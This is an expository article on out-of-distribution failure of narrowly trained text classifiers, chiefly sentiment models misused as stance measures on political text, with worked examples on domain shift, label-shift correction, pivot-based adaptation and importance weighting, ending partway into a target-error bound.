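# Out-of-distribution failure of models trained on narrow data

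## Narrow models and what changes when they leave their domain

A sentiment classifier estimates whether the overall tone of a text is positive or negative. Suppose a research group trains one on film reviews, checks its accuracy on other film reviews, and then runs it on political posts to find out how people feel about a new law. The classifier still scores every post, but many of the scores may be wrong, and usually nothing in the output shows which ones. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) failure. The posts come from a different probability distribution than the training data, and the accuracy measured on reviews does not carry over to them.

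The classifier in this example is a narrow model, trained for one task on data from one or a few domains. A domain is a kind of data with its own source, style and subject, such as film reviews or parliamentary speeches. The source domain supplied the training data, and the target domain is where someone applies the model. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) formally defines a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels, and a probability distribution over them. Reviews and posts can have the same possible inputs (strings of English) and the same possible labels ("positive" or "negative") but different distributions. Any such difference in distribution between source and target is called domain shift.

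Bestvater and Monroe observe in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that sentiment scoring has become a standard tool for political texts, even though the analyst often wants the author's stance, the position for or against a named target. Film reviews are convenient training data for sentiment models. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan chose them for an early sentiment classifier in *Thumbs up?* (2002) because large collections were already online and the reviewers' own star ratings supplied the labels, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand.

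### From word weights to a probability

The simplest classifiers of this sort treat a text as a bag of words. Each word in a fixed vocabulary has a slot in a long vector, which holds 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, so word order is lost. The vocabulary of Pang and colleagues had 16,165 entries, covering every word or punctuation mark that appeared at least four times in their 1,400 reviews, with a tag on words that followed a "not". Accuracy fell when they recorded how often each word occurred instead of whether it occurred, dropping from 82.9% to 72.8% for one method. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) reports the same preference for presence over counts.

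Training then attaches weights to the words. In the version called maximum entropy, word i has one weight for "positive" and one for "negative". To score a text, the program adds up the weights for each label over the words present, raises e to each of the two sums, and divides by the total so that the two results add to 1. With only two labels, all that matters is the difference between a word's two weights. Call that difference w, and let s be the sum of w over the words in the text. Then

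P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

When the sum s is zero, the probability of "positive" is 0.5, and each extra unit of s multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.7. Training adjusts the weights until the model's expected rate for each pairing of word and label equals the rate in the training data, so each weight summarizes how film reviewers used a word.

Suppose the classifier is given the post "Join the fight to repeal this cruel, corrupt law", and that training on reviews gave "fight" a weight of −0.3, "cruel" −1.1, "corrupt" −0.9 and the other words zero. The sum is −2.3. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the probability of "positive" is 1/11, or 0.09. The classifier therefore labels the post "negative" with a confidence (the probability a model assigns to its own answer) of 0.91. But the post's author supports repeal and is recruiting for the campaign. An analyst who counts positive posts as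 support for repeal will miscount this one.

The model is working as designed. The same three words in a review of a gangster film would also produce 0.09, because the calculation doesn't account for where a text came from. And if "repeal" never occurred in the training reviews, it has no entry in the vector, so it doesn't affect the score, even though a human reader would use it to understand the post's purpose.

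### What a test score covers

Pang and colleagues split their reviews into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated the parts. Their best accuracy was the 82.9% above. Two graduate students' hand-picked word lists reached 58% and 64% on the same reviews, so the learned weights were clearly more accurate. But every test review came from the same archive as the training reviews.

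How much such a test guarantees is a matter of arithmetic. Kouw and Loog state the standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the measured error by no more than

√[ (log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

where n is the number of examples and |H| is the number of classifiers under consideration. For one finished classifier and 1,000 fresh reviews (an invented case), log |H| is zero, and δ = 0.05 gives 0.043. If the classifier gets 17% of those reviews wrong, its error over all reviews of that kind is, with 95% probability, no more than about 21%.

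The guarantee applies only to reviews of the kind tested. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its own expected value. The error rate on political posts is a different expected value, so testing on a million reviews would shrink the 0.043 margin almost to zero without reducing the uncertainty about the error rate on posts.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes a model's error on the target domain as its error on the source domain plus a term for the change in distribution. An ordinary test measures only the source error. Without an assumption connecting the two domains, the added term can be any size, because a classifier can be perfect on everything the source contains and arbitrary elsewhere. Zhao gives three ways a model with tiny source error can fail: the new inputs lie in a region the source never covered, the new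 labels follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut that worked only in the source.

Pang and colleagues wrote that their methods "should be easily applicable to other domains as long as sufficient training data exists". That claim is about retraining on each new domain, so it doesn't support applying weights trained on reviews to posts. The group with the unlabelled posts also lacks the training data to retrain.

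### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its label. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pairing of text and label, factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each text is, and P(y|x) is how probable each label is, given the text. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) is how common each text is among those with a given label. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one of these factors.

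Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if a model trained on parliamentary speeches is applied to tweets, the texts are shorter and contain more slang and hashtags, but any given sentence would still have the same correct label. Kouw and Loog compare this to a survey about overcrowding taken in a city's main square. The survey includes too many people from the centre, but this doesn't change the opinions of people in the centre or at the edge.

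Label shift, also called prior shift, changes P(y) but not P(x|y). For example, negative posts become more common in the last weeks of a bitter campaign, but negative and positive posts each read as they did before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x): the right label for the same input is different. "Unpredictable to the very end" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a finance minister. The change can also come from the people who define the labels. Kouw and Loog cite a medical case in which the category "complications" came to include outcomes that it had not included before, so that the same patient now belonged in a different class. A political project that redefines "positive" as "supports the bill" does the same thing to every text it holds. (Their definition also holds P(x) fixed, which is tidier than most real cases.)

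Covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, which is incompatible with label shift, where P(x|y) stays fixed and the share of each label changes. If the share of positive texts falls under label shift, P(y|x) must change for every text whose label is uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses pneumonia as an example. A cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month, even though pneumonia causes coughing just as often in both. A model that assumes P(pneumonia|cough) is constant will therefore underestimate the outbreak.

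Which assumption is more plausible depends partly on the direction of causation. Lipton and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work that label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label. Sentiment data include both kinds, since a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the words of the review, while an annotator's label for a political post depends on the words already in the post. A move from star-rated reviews to hand-labelled posts therefore fits neither assumption cleanly.

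*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes a fourth kind of shift, in which an unknown distortion has altered the inputs, as when speech-recognition software transcribes a debate badly. In general, several shifts happen at once, and Kouw and Loog warn that learning will then often be impossible. The move from films to politics is surely one of these mixed cases. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable factor is stable. This seems right, because calling a shift "covariate shift" assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, and that assumption needs to be justified.

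### Correcting one score for label shift

When the assumption holds, we can correct the model's probabilities for the new label shares. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the model's probability for each label by that label's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add to 1.

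Take an invented model whose training texts were half positive, and a target domain where a quarter are positive. One post scores 0.60.

- The odds of "positive" are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
- The share of positives went from 0.50 to 0.25, a factor of 0.5. The share of negatives went from 0.50 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5. The odds therefore change by 0.5/1.5, or one third.
- The corrected odds are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.33.

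The post's classification changes from positive to negative even though the model stays the same. In this target domain, a post is more likely positive than not only if its raw score is above 0.75.

This kind of shift can arise within a single dataset. Pang and colleagues collected 1,301 positive reviews and 752 negative ones, so 63% were positive, but they trained and tested on 700 of each. If a model trained on that balanced sample gives a review a 0.40 probability of being positive, the probability should be raised to about 0.54 for the full collection, where positive reviews are more common.

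The correction improves accuracy, but the gains are fairly small. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it on sets with various proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 20%, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 92.2%, and at 50%, where there was nothing to correct, it stayed at 87.0%. These conditions were favorable because the test cases came from the same two class distributions as the training cases and, in this comparison, the experimenters knew the new proportions. The correction would suit a model trained on a balanced sample of political posts and applied to all of them. It will not fix the film-review model, because positive reviews and positive posts do not look alike.

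### Scores and kinds of model

Unequal classes also spoil accuracy as a measure. In a target domain where a quarter of posts are positive, a program that answers "negative" every time is 75% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of the items a model labels positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of the truly positive items that the model labels positive. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

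F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 posts are positive, and a model labels 200 posts positive, 120 of them correctly. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.48 and F1 is 0.53, while accuracy is much higher, at 79%. Many papers compute F1 for each class and report the plain average, called macro F1. In this example, macro F1 is 0.70 because the model does much better on the negative posts.

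Three kinds of tool recur in work on political text, and *Stay Tuned*, a paper in the journal *Political Analysis* on sentiment and stance, sorts methods in a similar way. A lexicon is a list of words with fixed positive or negative scores, which a program adds up or averages over a text. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on data for one task, such as labelled film reviews.

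### Five explanations

Researchers have offered five explanations for why the film-review model fails on the repeal post, and all five can be true of this case. The first is that the model estimates tone, while the analyst wanted to know who supports repeal. The second is that the inputs changed from reviews to posts, which statistical reweighting can correct if the same text still deserves the same label. The third is that the model may have learned cues that hold only in its training data, so that its weight on "corrupt" reflects a habit of film critics. The fourth is that past data cannot show what lies beyond them, so no number of reviews can settle the right answer for a text unlike any review. The fifth is that the training was too narrow, and if so, a model trained broadly enough will not have the problem.

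## The view that the model answers the wrong question

Film reviewers mostly use warm words for films they liked and harsh words for films they didn't, so a model that correctly classifies the tone of a review will usually get the verdict right too. Bestvater and Monroe argue that political writing often lacks this link between tone and opinion. Someone who favours gun rights can praise gun ownership or attack gun restrictions, and someone who wants Britain out of the European Union can sound enthusiastic about Brexit or furious about the EU. Protest movements form around grievances, so their supporters have reason to sound angry.

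Their explanation implies that the analyst made a measurement error with the repeal post. If that is the whole problem, estimating tone more accurately will not help.

### Stance depends on a target

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) presents the first set of tweets labelled for both sentiment and stance, with more than 4,000 tweets. To label stance, annotators saw a tweet together with a target, such as "Hillary Clinton" or "Legalization of Abortion", and judged whether the tweet's author was for or against the target, or whether the tweet gave no way to tell. They could also count indirect evidence, so a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up is against Donald Trump, even though its tone is positive and it never mentions him.

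One of their examples is the tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" The correct label is "favor" if the target is the legalization of abortion, and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. A sentiment classifier takes only the text as input, so it gives the tweet one score. An analyst who reads that score as stance will be wrong about one of the two targets, however good the classifier is.

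Asking for sentiment towards a named target removes only some of these errors. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, includes a tweet that is clearly negative towards Hillary Clinton, although its author clearly supports her.

Such cases are common. In *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) found that over 56% of the 2016 tweets supporting their target were negative in tone. The same was true of 54% of the supporting replies in a new set of 6,324 replies on subjects such as immigration and gender. For example, one user called climate change the biggest terror threat in the world, which is negative in tone but supports the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern".

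A later paper on stance detection, *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025), reports a strong correlation between sentiment and stance, partly on the same 2016 tweets. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because both find that opponents mostly write negatively. The 2025 paper's evidence that supporters write positively comes from P-Stance, a collection of tweets about American politicians, whereas four of the five targets in the 2016 tweets are causes or beliefs. People probably praise a politician they support more readily than a cause they support, in which case how well tone indicates stance depends on the topic.

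### Three collections of political text

Bestvater and Monroe measured the link between tone and stance in three collections of text. The first contains tweets about the Women's March, the protests of January 2017 against the incoming Republican administration in the United States. Felmlee and colleagues had scored 2.5 million of these tweets with VADER, a sentiment lexicon for social media, and had taken the positive average score as evidence of broad support. Bestvater and Monroe drew a new sample of about 20,000 tweets, which two coders labelled by hand for tone and for approval of the march.

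The second collection consists of 7,146 survey answers that mention Donald Trump. The survey asked people what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried, and the emotion in the question determined the label for tone. The label for stance came from the respondent's answer to a separate question about approval of Trump. If a respondent who disapproved of Trump was proud of the Democrats for standing up to him, the answer was therefore labeled positive in tone and opposed to Trump in stance.

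The third collection contains 3,660 tweets, again labelled by hand, about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. Christine Blasey Ford, a university professor, had accused Kavanaugh of sexually assaulting her when they were teenagers. His supporters were angry about the delay and the accusation, and his opponents about the nomination.

| Kavanaugh tweets | Positive tone | Negative tone |
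|---|---|---|
| Approves of confirmation | 521 | 1,467 |
| Opposes confirmation | 391 | 1,281 |

For a table with cells a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here ad − bc is 93,804 and the denominator is about 2,886,000, so r is 0.03. The tone was positive in 26% of supporters' tweets and 23% of opponents' tweets, so a tweet's tone is almost no help in predicting its author's side.

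Now imagine a program that reads tone perfectly, and an analyst who counts every positive tweet as approval and every negative one as opposition. The analyst would be right about 521 + 1,281 of the 3,660 tweets, or 49%. The same sum for the other two collections gives much better results:

| Collection | Correlation of tone and stance | Accuracy on stance of a perfect tone reader | Accuracy of always guessing the more common stance |
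|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March tweets | 0.44 | 78% | 87% |
| Survey answers on Trump | 0.51 | 76% | 60% |
| Kavanaugh tweets | 0.03 | 49% | 54% |

The Women's March result looks worse in the last column than its correlation suggests. Tone does help distinguish supporters from opponents there, since 78% of supporters' tweets were positive, compared with 19% of opponents' tweets. But supporters so outnumbered opponents that they also wrote 63% of the negative tweets. An analyst who equated negative tone with opposition would estimate opposition at 30%, compared with 13% in the hand labels.

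### The same tweets with a different label

Real programs also make mistakes about tone, and Bestvater and Monroe compared four methods to test how much a better program helps. VADER has over 7,500 terms, each rated from −4 to 4 by ten people, plus rules for features such as negation and capital letters. Lexicoder is a lexicon of 4,567 terms designed for political text. A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary that separates two classes of text by the words they contain. BERT is a pretrained language model that represents each word based on the words around it, so "love" can count differently in "I love all these protesters" and "I'd love it if all these protesters got arrested".

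They fine-tuned one BERT model on the tone labels and another on the stance labels, and did the same with two SVMs. They rotated the training and test parts as Pang and colleagues had, but with five parts instead of three. These are the average F1 scores for the Kavanaugh tweets:

| Classifier | F1 on tone | F1 on stance |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder | 0.788 | 0.572 |
| VADER | 0.754 | 0.514 |
| SVM trained on tone | 0.943 | 0.514 |
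| BERT trained on tone | 0.954 | 0.582 |
| SVM trained on stance | 0.584 | 0.935 |
| BERT trained on stance | 0.576 | 0.938 |

Replacing VADER with BERT trained on tone raises the score on tone by 0.20 but the score on stance by only 0.07, to a level the paper describes as little better than random. BERT trained on stance does well on stance and badly on tone, so the tone-trained model's low score on stance is not simply due to stance being harder to read from these tweets.

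The Kavanaugh test is especially useful because its training and test tweets came from the same collection. Slang, length, hashtags and subject matter were the same in both, and only the label changed. That change alone was enough to ruin the result. When a model trained on film reviews is applied to political posts, the vocabulary and the label both change, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy how much each contributed.

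On the survey answers, BERT trained on tone scored 0.875 when tested on tone but 0.724 when tested on stance, while BERT trained on stance scored 0.854 on stance. The loss is smaller here because tone and stance agree more often.

One weakness in the data is that the tone labels are less reliable than the stance labels. Bestvater and Monroe report in their *Appendix* that two coders who labelled the same 200 Kavanaugh tweets agreed on stance for 98% of them and on tone for 81%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.95 for stance and only 0.30 for tone. Sarcasm caused some of the disagreement. One tweet read "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation", and one coder took the congratulations at face value.

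Errors in the tone labels can't account for the main result, though they could have pushed the correlation towards zero. If the coder who found fewer positive tweets was always right, only 11 of the 200 tweets were positive, while stance was split almost evenly. A model that read tone perfectly and inferred stance from it would have labelled the other 189 opposed and been right about stance in fewer than 60% of cases.

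A more serious limit is that the coders had no neutral option, because almost all the tweets expressed a clear opinion. Stance is harder to judge in other material. In the 2016 study, Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people judge each tweet, and average agreement was 73%. They set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. A stance classifier should not be expected to score 0.94 on ordinary political posts, many of which take no side.

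Two simple repairs also failed. The first was to separate texts with mild language from those with very strong language, but Bestvater and Monroe found that tone and stance had correlations of only 0.05 in the moderate Kavanaugh tweets and 0.03 in the extreme ones. The second was to change the treatment of texts that contain none of a lexicon's words and so get no score, as happened with Lexicoder for 3,827 of the 7,146 survey answers. Guessing a label for these texts, dropping them, or counting them as errors changed the F1 scores a great deal, but the lexicons did worse on stance than on tone under all three treatments.

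### The effect on a later analysis

Researchers usually want to know how the opinions they label relate to something else, such as whether conservatives were more likely to support Kavanaugh. Bestvater and Monroe estimated each Twitter user's ideology from the accounts the user followed, then fitted a logistic regression. In it, the log of the odds of approval is a + b × ideology, and b measures how strongly approval rises as authors become more conservative. For the survey, they used the respondents' own ideology ratings. The table gives b for different measures of opinion. Values of b can be compared within a row but not between the survey and the tweets, because the ideology scales differ.

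| Collection | Tone measure | Stance measure | Hand labels or survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March tweets | −0.35 (VADER) | −0.76 (BERT) | −1.87 |
| Survey answers on Trump | 0.41 (BERT) | 0.99 (BERT) | 2.20 |
| Kavanaugh tweets | −0.005 (BERT) | 1.37 (BERT) | 2.16 |

With hand labels, each one-unit step to the right multiplies the odds that an author approves of Kavanaugh by e^2.16, or about 8.7. The fitted probability of approval rises from 3% for an author one unit left of zero to 66% for an author one unit right of it. With the tone measure, the probability is about 24% for both authors. A researcher who relied on tone would wrongly conclude that Kavanaugh was equally unpopular across the political spectrum.

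Bestvater and Monroe call the Women's March result a relatively minor misstep, because the tone measure at least gets the direction right. This seems too generous, since the measure would mislead anyone who cares about the size of an effect. In both the march tweets and the survey answers, it recovers less than a fifth of the coefficient found with people's own labels, even though tone and stance are moderately correlated.

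The stance measures also fall short. On the Kavanaugh tweets, a classifier with an F1 score of 0.938 still produced a coefficient more than a third too small. Random errors shrink the coefficient because they change the odds most where opinion is nearly unanimous. In an invented example, 2% of a liberal group approve of Kavanaugh and a classifier flips 6% of all labels at random. The measured share is 0.02 × 0.94 + 0.98 × 0.06, or about 8%, so the odds of approval rise from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 12. The reverse happens among strong conservatives, and the fitted curve flattens at both ends. Choosing the right quantity to measure matters a lot, but the remaining errors still need correction, and a labelled target sample helps with that.

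### Construct validity

Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is the concept a researcher wants to study, such as support for a nominee, and a measure is something the researcher can observe or compute. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two standard checks. A measure should correlate with things the construct should be related to (convergent validity), and it should be distinct from things that are not the construct (discriminant validity). BERT trained on tone fails both checks as a measure of support for Kavanaugh, because its predictions are unrelated to ideology and measure tone almost perfectly.

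Li and colleagues focus mainly on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent texts. They object to researchers who compute a distance between two embeddings and simply call it "novelty" or "creativity". Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose that hidden factors generate the texts. One is the construct to be measured, the others are nuisances such as topic and style, and all are independent normal variables with equal variance. Rotating these factors gives a new set, each a mixture of the old ones, that generates the same texts with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the texts therefore cannot identify which factor is the construct.

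That proof covers learning without labels. A film-review model learns from labels, but they leave a similar ambiguity. If harsh reviews are always unfavourable and warm reviews always favourable, a rule that tracks tone and a rule that tracks the author's verdict fit the reviews equally well, and more reviews of the same kind won't distinguish the two rules.

### Misuse or distribution shift

One could object that none of this is out-of-distribution failure. The model correctly estimates tone, and the analyst has used its output for a purpose it was never meant to serve. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the input distribution did not even change.

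Whether this counts as a shift depends on what y stands for in P(y|x). If y is tone, "cruel, corrupt" should get the same label in a film review and in the repeal post, and the objection is correct. If y is whether the author approves of the subject, this is concept shift, because the same words indicate disapproval of the film in the review and approval of repeal in the post. The user wants to predict approval and sees high accuracy in one domain and low accuracy in the other.

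The training data favours this second reading, at least for film reviews. Pang and colleagues took their labels from star ratings, which record verdicts, so a model trained on them has learned stance towards films, even though it is called sentiment. An analyst who uses the model to find supporters of repeal is asking much the same question about a new subject. The charge of misuse is fairer for VADER, because its raters scored the emotional value of words without reference to anyone's verdict.

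Both descriptions also lead to the same practical conclusions. Methods that correct for covariate shift can't repair this failure. Comparing old and new texts can't reveal it either, because the texts in the Kavanaugh experiment did not differ. But an analyst can often spot the problem before collecting any data by checking what question the annotators answered when they made the training labels. This check takes much less work than any statistical test, which seems a good reason to keep the measurement explanation separate from the others even if it is formally a kind of concept shift.

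### Negative words in company reports

A lexicon can also give the wrong tone when it is used in a new domain. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Finance researchers had been counting negative words in such texts with a Harvard word list developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald judged that 73.8% of the negative words counted with this list are not typically negative in finance. "Tax", "costs" and "capital" were among the most frequent of these. The list also includes "vice", which in these reports appears mostly in the title "vice-president".

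They distinguish two kinds of damage. Words like "tax" add noise, which weakens any relation between measured tone and other variables. Words like "mine" and "cancer" can create false relations, because they identify an industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone made up over a quarter of the words counted as negative. If mining shares happened to fall that year, a researcher might conclude that gloomy language predicts falling prices.

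Loughran and McDonald then made their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. When they sorted companies by the proportion of Harvard words in their reports, stock returns around the filing date showed no pattern. With the new list, companies that used more negative words had lower returns. The correlation was still weak, at −0.021 compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list, as one might expect when so much else moves stock prices.

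One of their results counts against the claim that a better algorithm can't fix the problem. They also tried multiplying each word's score by log(N/n), where N is the number of reports and n is the number containing the word. This gives less weight to words found in many reports, and a word found in every report gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. With this weighting, the Harvard list and the new list gave broadly similar results. The formula worked because the most frequent misclassified words, such as "tax" and "costs", appear in nearly every report, so it could discount them without using their meaning. The same method wouldn't work for the angry words in the Kavanaugh tweets, because they really are angry and both sides used them.

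### What "sentiment" means to a language model

Today an analyst may ask a large language model for the sentiment of each post instead of using a lexicon, but the word "sentiment" is ambiguous. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes two uses of it in the field, one that covers opinions in general and a narrower one that covers only whether an opinion is positive, neutral or negative. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, compares "sentiment" to a double-barrelled survey question, which asks about two things at once and leaves the researcher unsure which one people answered.

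Burnham tested how GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B interpreted the word "sentiment" by having each model label 2,390 tweets about politicians three times. One prompt asked for stance, one for emotional valence (how positive or negative the expressed emotion is), and one for "sentiment" with no definition. The sentiment labels agreed much more closely with the valence labels than with the stance labels. Burnham concludes that a researcher who asks for sentiment to measure opinion should expect the right label at most about two thirds of the time, before counting the model's ordinary mistakes.

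He also compared the models' labels with those that people had given the tweets. For all three models, the stance prompt recovered people's stance labels best, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the valence prompt. One would expect this order if "sentiment" mixes the two concepts. On a second set of 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for emotional valence, the valence prompt worked slightly better than the sentiment prompt, which again came second.

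These models are old by now, and newer ones may interpret the word differently. That uncertainty is itself a reason to avoid it. A prompt that names the target and asks whether the author supports it doesn't depend on how a particular model happens to understand "sentiment". (How well current models then judge stance is a question about broad training.)

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026) measures stance and sentiment separately in 2.7 million Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war. One annotator labelled 1,057 comments as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined, and Oded used these labels to check both a language model's labels and a smaller classifier trained on the language model's output. A separate model scored the comments' sentiment, so Oded could compare the tone of the two sides without using tone to assign comments to a side.

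### When stance tools fail too

If sentiment tools failed only because they answer the wrong question, a tool designed to detect stance should work wherever they fail. Sen, Flöck and Wagner (2020) tested this in *On the Reliability and Validity of Detecting Approval of Political Actors*, using tweets from five datasets about seven politicians, including Trump, Clinton, Macron and Putin. They agree that sentiment and stance are different things. One of their examples is a tweet by someone angry at "the lying media" for attacking Trump, which is negative in tone but signals approval of him.

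Sen and colleagues compared twelve methods by macro F1 over three labels (favor, against and none). Random guessing scored 0.31. The two ready-made stance detectors averaged 0.27 and 0.32 across the seven politicians. A tool for sentiment towards a named target averaged 0.36, and VADER, which ignores the target, averaged 0.43. The best result, 0.48, came from logistic regression, a simple classifier that they trained on 195 labelled tweets for each politician.

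Most of those politicians were absent from the stance detectors' training data, so some drop in scores was to be expected. But the better of the two detectors was trained on tweets about Trump, and it still scored only between 0.30 and 0.34 on three sets of tweets about him, compared with 0.61 on tweets about him from the competition it was built for.

Sen and colleagues traced part of the drop to the label "none". In the competition data, 254 of the 260 tweets with no stance on Trump did not mention him by name. In two of the other datasets, every tweet with no stance did mention him. The detector almost never gave the label "none" to a tweet that named Trump, so it labeled neutral remarks about him as support or opposition. It failed on tweets from a different collection even though it was answering the right question about the right person.

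## The view that the inputs changed and the change can be corrected

The stance detector that Sen and colleagues tested was built for the right task but still failed on tweets from a new collection. In cases like this, researchers in domain adaptation assume that the task stays the same while the texts differ, and they use what they know about the difference to correct the model. Some of that knowledge is easy to get, because anyone with unlabelled posts can count the words in them.

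Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied reviews of different kinds of products. People praise a novel and a blender in different words, and labelling reviews of every product by hand would be impractical. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), a later study of the same kind of Amazon reviews, includes examples. One book reviewer complains of "pedestrian writing" and "hackneyed character development", while a kitchen reviewer returns a deep fryer because its lid is defective. A positive kitchen review, of a device that stopped the neighbour's dogs from barking, contains many words like "feuds", "antagonized" and "fighting", which a model trained on book reviews could easily count as complaints.

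### Pivot words

Their method extends structural correspondence learning, which Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira had introduced in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*. It depends on pivots. Ziser and Reichart (2017), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, define these as features that are prominent in both domains and useful for the task. "Excellent" and "waste" would be plausible pivots for books and kitchen goods. Given labelled book reviews and unlabelled reviews of both kinds, the method has four steps:

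1. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs in it. This needs no sentiment labels, because the program can see for itself whether "waste" is there.
2. Read off the weight that each of these classifiers gives to every other word. If "hackneyed" tends to appear near "waste" in book reviews, and "defective" does so in kitchen reviews, both get a high weight in the classifier for "waste".
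3. Put these weights in a table with one row per word and one column per pivot. Compress the columns to a few dimensions with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers.
4. Compute each review's position on these dimensions, and use it when training the sentiment classifier on the labelled book reviews.

None of the labelled reviews used to train the classifier contain "defective". But the classifier has learned that reviews are usually negative when words like "hackneyed" place them on one side of some dimension, and "defective" places a kitchen review on the same side.

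This works if the pivots mean the same thing in both domains. In the running example, "cruel" and "corrupt" look like good pivots because they are common in both film reviews and political posts, and they predict the label in the reviews. The original model ignored "repeal", but the repaired model would probably count it as negative, because it appears near "cruel" and "corrupt" in the unlabelled posts. The repaired model would then be worse than the original for an analyst who wants to find supporters of repeal.

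### Weighting the old data

A second group of corrections changes how much each training text counts, without changing its words. Suppose a sentiment model misclassifies 5% of long texts and 30% of short ones, and that the source domain is mostly long reviews while the target domain is mostly short posts.

| | Long texts | Short texts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 5% | 30% | |
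| Share of the source | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Share of the target | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Weight (target share ÷ source share) | 0.22 | 8 | |

The model's error rate has more than tripled, although it is no worse at either length than before. An analyst who knows the shares of long and short texts can calculate the new rate without labelling any posts. Importance weighting counts each mistake on a long source review as 0.22 and each mistake on a short one as 8, which gives an average of 0.9 × 0.22 × 5% + 0.1 × 8 × 30%, or 25%. The same weights can be used in training, where an error on a short review then counts 36 times as much as an error on a long one, so training puts more emphasis on short texts.

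The cost is a noisier estimate. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of Hoeffding's inequality for samples that combine several sources with unequal weights. If group j makes up a share βⱼ of n texts and has a share αⱼ after weighting, the sample is as informative as an unweighted one of size

n / (α₁²/β₁ + α₂²/β₂ + …)

With the long and short reviews treated as two groups, 1,000 weighted reviews have an effective sample size of 1,000 / (0.2²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1), or about 155. The 95% margin of error grows from 4.3 percentage points to 10.9 because the 100 short reviews now carry 80% of the weight. If only 1% of the reviews were short, each short review would need a weight of 80, and the 1,000 reviews would count as about 16.

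These weights correct only for length. They give the right answer only if short reviews are as hard for the model as short posts, which is doubtful when the posts are about a tax bill. A full correction would weight each text x by P_target(x)/P_source(x), the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the source domain. Nobody knows these probabilities for whole texts, but a classifier can estimate the ratio if it is trained on equal numbers of source and target texts to tell which domain each one came from. If the classifier gives a review a probability p of being a post, the review's weight is p/(1 − p), so a review with p = 0.8 counts four times.

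The method therefore needs source texts that closely resemble target texts. When the classifier can separate the two almost perfectly, nearly every review gets a weight close to zero, and a few unusual ones determine the result. A text that could never occur in the source has no defined weight, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Even good weights can't add information to a text. If a twelve-word post contains too little evidence to show what its author thinks, weighting will correctly predict a high error rate but won't lower it.

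### A bound on the target error

How much can go wrong if someone simply applies the old model? Ben-David and colleagues answer with an inequality. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all those that add up word weights. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is what an ordinary test measures.

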